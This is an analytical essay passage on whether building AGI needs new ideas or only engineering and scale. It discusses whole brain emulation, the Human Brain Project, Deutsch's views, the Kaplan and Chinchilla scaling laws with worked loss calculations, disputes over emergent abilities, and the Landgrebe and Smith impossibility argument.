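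Bennett also objects to treating intelligence as a property of software, a mistake Bennett calls computational dualism, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. The same program can succeed or fail depending on the hardware that turns its output into behaviour and on the surroundings, which include the people who judge the result. This is a good objection to ranking programs in isolation, but it is weaker against AIXI as a guide for a machine whose hardware is already fixed, since the hardware can count as part of the environment the agent has to learn about.

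Bennett prefers to measure how well software, hardware and environment adapt together, and uses "AGI" for a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. He also argues that an agent should prefer the least specific hypothesis that meets its requirements, rather than the simplest one. Doing so improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500 percent in experiments on binary arithmetic, which is a narrow test. Bennett acknowledges that optimising the hardware as well as the software means searching an infinite space of possible bodies.

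### Whether a specification leaves only engineering

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, nobody could carry out the AIXI specification. Veness and colleagues compare it to minimax, the rule for perfect play in games such as chess. Programmers had that rule from the start and knew what to approximate, but they still needed new ideas, such as pruning, to write programs that played well.

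AIXI gives builders less help than minimax gave chess programmers. Its weighted sum cannot be calculated even for a simple environment, so builders usually have no correct action to compare an approximation against. AIXI also has no counterpart to the threshold theorem for quantum computers, so nobody knows how close an approximation must come. Hutter's definition therefore leaves a partly scientific problem, because someone still has to discover which methods work in the real world with feasible amounts of computation, and the definition does not indicate how hard that will be.

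*Toward the Starting Line*, a 2017 position paper, starts from practical methods but gives no specification for an AGI. It recommends treating an AGI as a control system, like an autopilot, that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Its builders could use established theories of control, signals, information and networks. They would assemble the system from many complex units, much as an organism is made of cells, and combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

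Systems engineers normally begin with a statement of requirements, but the paper concedes that nobody has a clear mathematical description of creativity, flexibility or autonomy. It relies instead on the hope that "we will know it when we see it". It acknowledges that theories like Hutter's provide part of the answer, but finds no obvious route from them to human-like AI. Despite its title, the paper therefore rejects the engineering claim. It argues that AGI research needs a big conceptual leap before incremental progress can begin, and that builders must first understand the principles behind biological intelligence.

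Language models more than doubled their score on one measure of AGI between 2023 and 2025, although researchers still had neither clear requirements nor a settled theory of how the brain works. This counts against the view that these had to come first.

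## 2005 to 2025: copying the brain as an engineering project

Whole brain emulation means copying a working brain in enough detail that the copy behaves like the original. Someone who did this might therefore not need a theory of intelligence or a statement of requirements. Supporters could cite physics to argue that a computer can run such a copy, and from 2008 they had a plan that listed the necessary technologies and estimated the computing power required.

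### The argument from physics

The argument runs as follows:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer with the right program can simulate any finite physical system.
3. So some program would make a computer respond as a brain does, and a computer could do whatever a brain can do.

The Church-Turing thesis covers only rule-following, so it does not support step 2. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a version for physical objects. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, stated that "every finitely realizable physical system can be perfectly simulated" by a universal computing machine that operates "by finite means". This is now known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. Its terms have exact meanings:

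- **Finitely realizable systems** include any object on which someone could do an experiment.
- **Finite means** require that each step takes at least some minimum time, involves only a finite part of the machine, and follows a rule that someone could write out in full.
- **A perfect simulation** gives every possible result of every experiment the same probability as the real system does.

A perfect simulation of a person's brain would therefore only have to make each possible remark as likely as the brain makes it, not predict which one the person will make next.

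Turing's machine cannot meet this standard in classical physics, where quantities such as position vary continuously and a system has more possible states than the machine has possible inputs. Deutsch described a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as physicists know, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system. An ordinary computer might still be enough to copy a brain, because it can approximate a continuous system in small steps, and Deutsch's machine computes no function that Turing's cannot, although it does some tasks faster.

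Deutsch presented his principle as a claim about nature, comparable to the conservation of energy. No experiment could refute it directly, because nobody can try every program, but a well-tested physical theory that contradicted it would refute it. He thought a theory could consistently allow a device to solve problems no Turing machine can. Penrose, who submitted Deutsch's paper to the Royal Society, later argued that the brain relies on physics of that kind. In a 2012 passage quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, Deutsch wrote that he had proved the universality of computation in the 1980s. But his proof takes quantum theory as a premise, so the principle is still a conjecture about physics, though a well-supported one.

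Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) argues more briefly that the brain thinks, so it seems natural that a machine could too. This treats the brain as an existence proof. It shows that matter can be generally intelligent in a small space and on little power, but not necessarily how to build something that is. Extending the conclusion to computers requires Deutsch's principle, which guarantees only that a suitable program exists. The principle gives no method for finding the program and no limit on its running time. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have since objected that nobody can obtain a good enough mathematical model of the brain, and the argument from physics does not rule out that possibility.

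### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, tried to supply what the argument leaves out. They acknowledged that simulating a brain might be intractable. But they thought emulation had a well-defined goal, and that extrapolating current technology might be enough to reach it, whereas AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from success. Their plan requires three capabilities:

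- **Scanning:** technicians preserve a brain chemically, slice it and image it finely enough to show individual synapses, the contacts through which neurons pass signals.
- **Interpretation:** software traces each neuron through the images, identifies its type and its synapses, and estimates properties such as the strength of each connection.
- **Simulation:** a computer repeatedly updates the state of every part, and exchanges signals with a simulated body and surroundings.

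Sandberg and Bostrom argued that nobody needs to understand the whole brain to copy it. The builders need a database of its parts and the local rules by which the parts affect one another. For example, if coordinated rhythms among neurons matter for thought, a correct simulation of the neurons will produce those rhythms even if nobody knows what they are for. If Sandberg and Bostrom are right, the conceptual obstacle McCarthy saw would not stop the project. They added that some understanding is still necessary, because researchers must know which properties to record and how to test the result.

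The plan also assumes what they call scale separation, meaning that above some level of detail, the finer workings no longer matter. A program can imitate an old computer by tracking its bits and ignoring the electrons in its circuits. A turbulent fluid has no such level, because small disturbances keep affecting large ones. If the brain resembles the fluid in this respect, emulation is not feasible. Most participants at a 2007 workshop expected the right level to be somewhere from the second to the fourth row of this table:

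| What the program tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Year a million dollars buys the processing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | 2008 to 2023 |
| Each neuron's firing and the state of its synapses | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019 to 2042 |
| Voltages and currents within each neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033 to 2068 |
| Concentrations of small molecules as well | 10^6 | 10^25 | 2044 to 2087 |
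| Every molecule | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2111 to 2201 |

Sandberg and Bostrom extrapolated the earlier years from supercomputers and the later ones from ordinary computers. The estimates are rough. In the second row, 10^15 connections, each needing 10 operations per step at 1,000 steps per second, come to 10^19 operations per second, ten times the figure they printed. They pointed out that a tenfold error shifts the date by only about five years.

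The slower trend has been more accurate. At that rate, a billion dollars would buy 10^18 operations per second in about 2023. The American supercomputer Frontier passed that speed in 2022 and cost roughly 600 million dollars. On the same trend, a billion-dollar machine could run the simulation in the third row in 2049.

### The position in 2025

Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately. They expected computing power and money for scanning facilities to be the main limits on large simulations. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes how far researchers had come 17 years later. A connectome is a complete map of a nervous system's wiring.

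| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, in several individuals | Crawling, and movement guided by chemicals |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete adult brains | Whole-brain models that predict responses during feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | Roughly 100 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2 percent of the brain | Detailed pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
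| Human | About 10^11 | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Runs near human scale with highly simplified neurons |

The cost of mapping a neuron fell from about 16,500 dollars for the first worm connectome to about 100 dollars in recent work on young zebrafish, partly because AI programs now do most of the tracing. Mapping a human brain still faces obstacles of money and know-how. Even at the zebrafish price it would cost ten trillion dollars, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images would also fill at least two billion terabytes.

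The worm is a better test of the idea because its nervous system is small enough to simulate on a home computer and researchers published its wiring in 1986. Yet nobody has emulated it. The OpenWorm project, begun in 2011, can reproduce basic crawling, but its simulated nerves send signals to the body and receive none back. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm added that feedback and reproduces the zigzag path of a worm following a chemical. It includes 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, and its builders had to adjust the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms.

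A wiring diagram leaves out much of what determines behaviour. It shows that neuron A contacts neuron B, but electron microscope images reveal little about how strong the contact is, or whether A excites or inhibits B. If ten connections could each excite or inhibit, 2^10 = 1,024 different circuits would fit the same diagram. A single scan also doesn't show how the connections change as the animal learns.

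Some signals do not follow the wiring. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can pass between neurons with no direct contact. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated single neurons with light and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that differed from those expected from the anatomy. No worm simulation yet includes neuropeptides.

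Recordings of living animals can supply some of the missing information, but nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once while resolving each electrical pulse. Recordings can also be ambiguous. If neurons A and B become active together, A may be driving B, or a third neuron may be driving both, and only an experiment that stimulates A can settle it. Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the next moments of activity. The predictions held for about 20 time steps, and the results imply that reaching 180 would require recordings from about 8,400 worms, which is a large but ordinary job. However, a network that predicts activity is not an emulation, because it need not work the way the worm does.

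Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of such data a more fundamental limit than hardware. They also report that researchers still don't know which biological details a faithful copy needs, so scale separation is as open a question as it was in 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom may be right that nobody has to understand the whole brain, but understanding how its parts work has turned out to be a large scientific problem. None of this proves that emulation will fail. Fewer than 500 people work directly on it, and one group has proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to the others, which would take thousands of hours of experiments.

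### The Human Brain Project

Europe funded a much larger effort. The neuroscientist Henry Markram, who started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, said in a 2009 talk that researchers could build a simulated human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Commission selected his Human Brain Project as a flagship programme, with planned funding of about a billion euros over a decade. In 2015 Blue Brain published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. Researchers had measured only a small share of the connections, so they used an algorithm to infer the rest.

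The larger project was already in trouble. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its management and narrow scientific approach, and many thought it far too early to simulate a whole brain. A mediation committee agreed that the project had raised unrealistic expectations. The project changed its leadership and moved towards building shared tools for neuroscience. It ended in September 2023 without having simulated a human brain. It had spent about 600 million euros and produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, computing services and thousands of papers.

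This outcome refutes Markram's forecast. It is weaker evidence about whether the goal is achievable, since the project abandoned that goal years before its funding ended. But the critics' main scientific complaint was that too little was known to build the simulation, and a larger computer would not have supplied the missing measurements.

### Kurzweil against Allen and Greaves

Ray Kurzweil had made the most confident forecast. In *So what is the singularity?* (Kurzweil, 2005), he predicted that machines would match the range and subtlety of human intelligence within a quarter of a century, or by 2030. According to *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, he thought people doubt such forecasts because they expect linear progress when progress is largely exponential. He often cited the Human Genome Project, which had sequenced about 1 percent of the genome halfway through its schedule.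 If the completed share doubles every year, 1 percent becomes 100 percent in about seven years.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves replied in 2011 that human-level AI needs software as well as faster hardware. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists the three sources of software they considered: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. They expected none of these by 2045. Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake, the idea that understanding of a natural system grows more slowly as scientists learn more about it, even while computers speed up, because further progress needs more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories.

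Lincoln Cannon replied within days, in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), that this misses the point of emulation, because scanning allows people to simulate systems they do not understand. In his own reply, *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book he was criticising. Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple, because it has to fit in the genome. The genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes. Kurzweil estimated that removing repetition would reduce this to 50 megabytes, about half of which concerns the brain. That leaves 25 megabytes, a fifth of the storage Turing had allowed for his imitation game.

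The genome argument is a good reply to the view that evolution designed every circuit in the brain separately. But the genome works only through the chemistry of a cell, so 25 megabytes is not the length of a program that would run on a computer. Even a short program can be very hard to find, since there are 2^200,000,000 possible 25-megabyte programs. The genome also describes how to grow a brain but doesn't contain what an adult has learned, so the argument supports Turing's plan for a child machine more than the plan to copy an adult brain, which needs thousands of terabytes.

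The exponential trends that Kurzweil relied on appear in measurements of the brain. The rate at which researchers can record neural data rose about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2025, doubling every two and a half years. But this doesn't show that understanding of the brain is doubling too, because nobody can say what percentage of the brain scientists understand. Progress in sequencing a genome can be measured that way because sequencing repeats one procedure a known number of times. Research on the worm fits the complexity brake better. Four decades after the first wiring diagram, researchers are still finding kinds of signalling that their models leave out.

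However, Allen and Greaves's argument holds only if all three routes fail, and the brain's complexity is evidence mainly against understanding or duplicating it. Language models, which researchers developed without a settled theory of the brain, belong to the third route.

### Deutsch's missing idea

Deutsch had supplied the main premise of the argument from physics, but he rejected the engineering claim. In an essay for *Aeon* (shorter version on the Oxford Martin School website, 2012), he wrote that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. He thought the universality of computation meant that AGI was possible, but that it was not imminent. According to io9's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?*, he thought AGI would require a major breakthrough in understanding how human thought works, and that philosophers would have to contribute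 to it.

Programmers normally begin with a specification, such as the tax due on each level of income, and write code that meets it. In a passage quoted in *Creative blocks*, Deutsch writes that nobody can specify in this way what distinguishes human brains. He believes the difference is creativity, by which he means the ability to produce new explanations. A programmer who could specify a new explanation in advance would already have produced it. Deutsch also doesn't think that imitating outward signs of intelligence would help. In a passage quoted in *[LINK] David Deutsch on why we don’t have AGI yet “Creative Blocks*, he remarks that programmers could easily make a computer use a mirror to infer facts about itself.

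Deutsch also thought that most AI researchers had the wrong theory of knowledge. According to the introduction to his later essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists guess their theories and use evidence only to test them. In 2012, Deutsch gave the example of having seen thousands of dates, all beginning with 19, yet not being surprised when the year 2000 began with 20, because he understood how calendars work. He concluded that a machine that only extends past patterns will not think as people do, and that builders need a philosophical theory of how minds create explanations, though he allowed that only one idea might be missing.

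The calendar example counts only against crude extrapolation. A program that notices that each year is one more than the last will predict 2000, and Solomonoff's theory of prediction gives a reason to prefer that simple rule. Deutsch's point about specification is stronger, but it does not apply to every new idea. Programmers can specify how to check a mathematical proof without knowing the proof, which is how a program could settle the Robbins problem. The difficulty remains where nobody can write down a test for a good answer, as with a new scientific explanation. A system might still learn to recognise good explanations from examples or practice, as AlphaGo Zero learned to judge positions in Go. One reader, quoted alongside the essay in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, objected that AI research had made real progress and cited models that reason with probabilities.

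Deutsch's principle implies that AGI could be built without a theory of creativity. If a computer can simulate any finite physical system, an accurate copy of a creative brain would be creative even if its builders could not explain why. The idea he considers missing is therefore necessary only for people who want to program an AGI rather than copy a brain or train a system they do not understand.

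## 2012 to 2022: scaling laws and the case for building larger models

In 2012, the year of Deutsch's essay, a neural network from the University of Toronto won ImageNet, an annual contest in recognising objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. Its main ideas, including backpropagation, dated from the 1980s. The biggest changes since then were in the number of labelled photographs and the speed of the chips used for training. Old ideas could apparently produce much better results with more data and computing power, and by 2020 researchers could estimate the improvement.

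### The Bitter Lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton turned this kind of experience into a general rule. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that general methods which exploit computing power win in the end, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers tend to build their own understanding of a subject into a program. This helps at first, but then progress levels off, and a method that relies on far more computation overtakes them. He gave four examples:

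- **Chess:** Deep Blue's victory through massive search dismayed researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game.
- **Go:** the same thing happened twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves.
- **Speech recognition:** in a competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.
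- **Vision:** networks that learn from images replaced programs that searched for edges and other features chosen by people.

Sutton concluded that builders should program only search and learning, the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation, and let the machine discover for itself how to think about space, objects or other agents. By this standard, Cyc was wrong from the start to rely on knowledge written by hand.

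The four cases are good evidence against writing knowledge by hand, but they support the engineering claim less directly. Sutton doesn't claim that anyone has found the right methods of search and learning. The winners in his examples needed ideas as well as hardware, and he notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, a design that looks for the same pattern everywhere in an image. His rule also gives no quantities, so a laboratory could not use it to calculate what a larger computer would achieve.

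### The first scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues supplied such quantities for one task, predicting text. They mainly studied transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017 that learns which earlier parts of a passage matter for what comes next. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The model's loss at each point is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50 percent gives a loss of 0.69, and 1 percent gives 4.6. The error that scaling laws predict is the average loss over a long text.

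Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable weights in the network, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss fell smoothly as models, data and computing power grew. For the best use of a computing budget C, they found

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050,

where C₀ is a fitted constant. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(-0.05), or 0.89, which is a reduction of 11 percent. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much. Returns diminish steeply, but they are predictable, and the shape of the network made little difference. A laboratory could now train some small models and estimate the loss of a much larger one before paying for it.

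Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory to explain these laws, and they warned that this made it hard to know when to trust them. They also showed that the laws must eventually fail. They recommended increasing the amount of training text so slowly that, at a large enough scale, the law for computing power would predict a lower loss than the law for data allowed. They estimated that this would happen at a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten.

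### Larger models or more text

Kaplan and colleagues recommended using a tenfold increase in computing power to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. The largest models of the next two years had between 175 and 530 billion parameters, and developers trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this was a poor use of the money. After training more than 400 models, they concluded that model size and training data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold budget. The two results differed partly because of the training schedule, which sets how a program changes the weights, in large steps at first and smaller steps later. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model. Losses measured partway through a run came before the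 final small steps, so training on less text looked less effective than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues matched each schedule to the length of its run.

They fitted their results with the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra loss from using a model of limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

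For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the calculation is:

- **Size:** (7 × 10^10)^0.34 ≈ 4,868, and 406.4/4,868 ≈ 0.0835.
- **Data:** (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 2,517, and 410.7/2,517 ≈ 0.1632.
- **Total:** 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937.

Multiplying both quantities by ten divides the size term by 10^0.34 ≈ 2.19 and the data term by 10^0.28 ≈ 1.91. The table compares the results with the formula's prediction for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. The 70-billion-parameter model is Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusion.

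| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.0521 | 0.2511 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0835 | 0.1632 | 1.937 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.0382 | 0.0856 | 1.814 |

Chinchilla used about the same computing power as Gopher and beat it on a wide range of tests. It answered 67.5 percent of questions correctly in an exam covering 57 subjects, over seven percentage points more than Gopher. This was a success for the method, because the researchers made their prediction before they trained the model. The gain came from a better understanding of how to train models and required no extra hardware.

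The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so the model in the last row would need a hundred times as much as Chinchilla. The avoidable part of the loss, everything above 1.69, would fall by half. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the correct next token would rise from 14.4 to 16.3 percent, while a perfect predictor would reach only 18.5 percent.

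Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later checked the constants by recovering 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph and fitting the same formula again. The published constants fitted these points badly for two reasons. They had been rounded, with b given as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, and the fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original researchers confirmed. The new estimates are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

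With these constants, the loss is 1.974 for Chinchilla and 1.886 for a model with ten times as many parameters and training tokens, an improvement of 0.088 rather than the 0.123 given by the original constants. The original constants had put the larger model's loss at 1.814, slightly below the new estimate of what a perfect predictor could achieve, although that estimate has a standard error of 0.03. The correction still supports the practical advice. The new constants agree with the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, whereas the original ones implied about 70.

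The choice of formula also affects the predictions. *Skaling* (2026) compares this formula with a newer alternative on the same training runs. Both predicted the most distant runs about equally well when fitted to the full set, but the older formula's error on those runs was about six times as large when they were fitted to a restricted selection. A curve that closely matches the existing measurements can therefore still give poor predictions for a much larger model.

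### What average loss leaves out

None of these calculations predicts which tasks a model will be able to do. Suppose one token in every 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model raises the probability it gives the right answer from 1 percent to 90 percent. The model has learned to add, but its average loss falls by only ln(90)/100,000, or 0.000045. A slight improvement at guessing common words would lower the loss by much more.

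Kaplan and colleagues had anticipated this problem. They wrote that smooth improvement in the loss might hide changes in what a model can do, just as smooth economic growth does not show which technologies produced it. They called for research on whether a lower loss improves performance on tasks.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models of different sizes performed equally well on the same tasks once they had reached the same loss, provided that they had the same design and were trained on text from the same source. A model's loss is therefore a partial guide to its ability. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, and nobody could have found that value by extrapolating from weaker models.

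### The dispute over sudden gains

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues had collected dozens of similar cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. GPT-3's scores on a set of arithmetic problems, for example, stayed close to zero until the model had 13 billion parameters, then rose sharply. Asking models to write out intermediate steps helped them with mathematical word problems only once they had roughly 100 billion parameters.

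One of their cases, a test called Word in Context, bears directly on the engineering claim. It tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even at its largest size, 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that the design might be at fault, because the model used only the words before each point in the text and not those after it. Google's PaLM model had the same limitation but succeeded at 540 billion parameters, so scale had overcome what looked like a fault in the design.

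Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it succeeds with probability p^5:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.03 percent |
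| 40 percent | 1 percent |
| 60 percent | 8 percent |
| 80 percent | 33 percent |
| 95 percent | 77 percent |

The first column rises steadily, but the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that continuous measures show "smooth, continuous, predictable changes in model performance". They allowed that some jumps might be genuine.

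Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation in their own paper. In six of the tasks, they found that the probability of the right answer was already improving while the scores were still close to chance. But they thought strict scoring could not be the whole explanation, because jumps also occurred in multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single choice. Du and colleagues still found thresholds when they used continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. This is evidence that real jumps can happen, but changes in vocabulary are very different from the abilities in dispute.

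Strict scoring clearly explains some of the jumps, including at least part of the one in arithmetic. Where it does, it supports the engineering claim, because a laboratory could anticipate an ability by using a finer measure. Genuine thresholds would make planning harder, because a larger model might acquire an ability nobody expected or fail to acquire the one its builders wanted, and the scaling law would look the same in both cases.

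### "The Game is Over"

In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single model that could perform about 600 tasks, including playing video games and holding a conversation. A columnist doubted that this was a step towards AGI, and Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, replied on Twitter. The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* quotes him: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

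De Freitas's message contains one of the strongest published versions of the engineering claim, but the rest of the message weakens it. His list of what remained to be done included smarter memory, more kinds of input and innovative data as well as bigger models. Nobody knew whether existing ideas were enough to build a smarter memory. His evidence was also limited. According to O'Reilly's *Scaling False Peaks*, DeepMind had designed Gato to test whether one agent could learn many tasks and then pick up others with little extra data. Success at that does not show that a larger Gato would match people at most tasks. O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* objects that, without a good definition of intelligence, nobody can say scale is the only problem left.

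The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had been making the opposite case for years. In 2018 he listed ten weaknesses of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. They included its need for huge amounts of data, its difficulty in applying what it had learned to new situations, and its failure to distinguish causes from correlations. He argued that researchers would have to combine it with other methods, such as the manipulation of symbols, to reach AGI. In March 2022 he suggested in an essay that deep learning might be approaching a wall. Marcus, in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, later summarised the essay's claims:

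- Scale is not everything.
- Researchers have no serious solution to compositionality, the understanding of a whole through its parts.
- Models will go on making things up.
- Reliability will remain a problem.
- Misinformation is unlikely to be solved soon.
- Large language models will not lead to AGI, which needs a new paradigm.

In the last claim, Marcus asserts a conceptual obstacle, but his other claims do not establish it. They describe faults in existing systems, which may come from a missing idea, too little training or a model that is too small. Word in Context shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart in advance. Marcus's argument would have been stronger if he had explained why each fault must persist at any scale.

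The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a more general criticism in 2021, identifying four mistaken assumptions behind overconfident forecasts. The first is that progress on a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence, which is Dreyfus's first-step fallacy. The second is that tasks people find easy are also easy for machines. She argued that researchers also mislead themselves by using words such as "understand" and "learn" for what programs do, and by assuming that intelligence needs a brain but not a body. Scaling laws do not answer the first point, because they show that the loss keeps falling along the same curve but not that reducing it further leads to AGI.

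### A "math problem" or an engineering problem

The same disagreement appeared at about this time in an online forum, where one writer argued that reaching AGI was "a math problem, not an engineering problem", and that people who expected it within 10 to 20 years were ignoring the algorithms that someone still had to invent. The writer added that creative insights do not come on command and that a mathematical problem can stay open for a thousand years. The writer used "math" to describe a conceptual obstacle and offered no proof that anything was impossible.

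A first reply rejected both labels. It accepted that AGI might need new ideas, but pointed out that researchers had been producing them steadily. Deep learning and transformers had both arrived within a couple of decades, so even if AGI needed two more advances of that size, the field might make them within twenty years. This reasonably answers the claim that discovery is hopelessly unpredictable, but it assumes the past rate will continue, and nobody knows how many ideas are missing.

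Another participant thought that GPT-3 could probably become AGI with scaling and minor changes, and gave an argument:

1. The scaling laws will continue to hold, so the loss will approach its minimum.
2. A model can reach a low enough loss only if it is capable of intellectual work comparable to a person's.
3. Small additions, such as letting the model call itself repeatedly, will then be enough to bring out that ability.

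The argument depends mostly on its second step. Some text records difficult intellectual work, and predicting it perfectly would require great ability, but the argument doesn't specify how low the loss must be. On the original constants, Chinchilla's loss was already within 0.25 of the minimum, and the model was far from AGI. Any ability it lacked would have to come from reducing that remaining loss. But much of the remainder also reflects trivia about names, dates and style, and a model might remove most of it by learning the trivia.

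### What language researchers thought

These public arguments gave a misleading impression of what researchers believed. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked whether existing techniques, given the data and computing power that could become available this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in the field. Only 17 percent agreed. Respondents had expected 47 percent to, the largest gap between predicted and actual agreement in the survey.

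About half of the researchers surveyed thought that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, and a similar share thought it would require other assumptions designed by experts. About 72 percent thought the field focused too much on scale, yet 57 percent agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards AGI. Many researchers evidently thought that scaling had brought real progress but would not be enough.

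The results cover 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field, about 5 percent of those eligible. Americans were overrepresented, 73 percent of respondents worked in universities, and many had heard of the survey through Twitter. The statement was also easy to reject, because a single important problem that needed a new technique would make it false. Still, the statement is close to the engineering claim restricted to language, which is much easier to satisfy than AGI. If most specialists doubted even that, de Freitas was not speaking for a consensus. The majority may have been wrong, and the survey took place a few months before ChatGPT appeared.

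### What happened to the predictions

The gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 show that deep learning was not close to a wall. Marcus was right for longer about unreliability, since in November 2023 he could still point to models that invented facts and made ridiculous errors. Among the arguments for scaling, the advice to put most new computing power into larger models lasted only two years. The claim that everything now depended on scale was also wrong if "scale" means only model size and data.

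From 2024, developers made large gains by using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. A model attempts many problems, and training strengthens the patterns that led to correct answers. The model also spends more computation on each question, writing out and checking intermediate steps before it answers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes these models' ability to carry out multi-step tasks to large-scale reinforcement learning combined with search while they work on an answer. Learning and search are the two methods Sutton had recommended, so his rule has held up well. But developers had to work out how to apply them to language models, and no scaling law of 2020 or 2022 had predicted the gains.

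## 2021 to 2026: arguments that AGI is mathematically impossible or intractable

While developers were improving language models, several researchers argued that AGI is mathematically impossible or would require more computation than is feasible. Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith made the broadest claim, that no computer program can achieve AGI. In 2024, a group of cognitive scientists claimed to have proved that no method of learning from data can produce a human-like machine in a realistic time. Other theorists proved limits on the transformer, the network design behind LLMs. The narrower claims generally have stronger proofs.

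### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith first applied their reasoning to language, in a 2021 paper. They argued that people in a conversation keep creating new contexts and changing their intentions, and that AI models cannot reproduce this. They extended the argument to all of intelligence in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and answered its critics in October 2026. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, claim that no machine will ever achieve AGI. Their argument has four steps:

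1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. A machine with human-level intelligence would therefore need an adequate model of what produces human intelligence, which is a living person in natural and social surroundings.
3. That is a complex system. Its parts depend on one another and evolve, several forces act on them at once, it never settles into equilibrium, and its behaviour depends on context. Even its range of possible states does not stay fixed.
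4. Nobody can construct an adequate model of a complex system.

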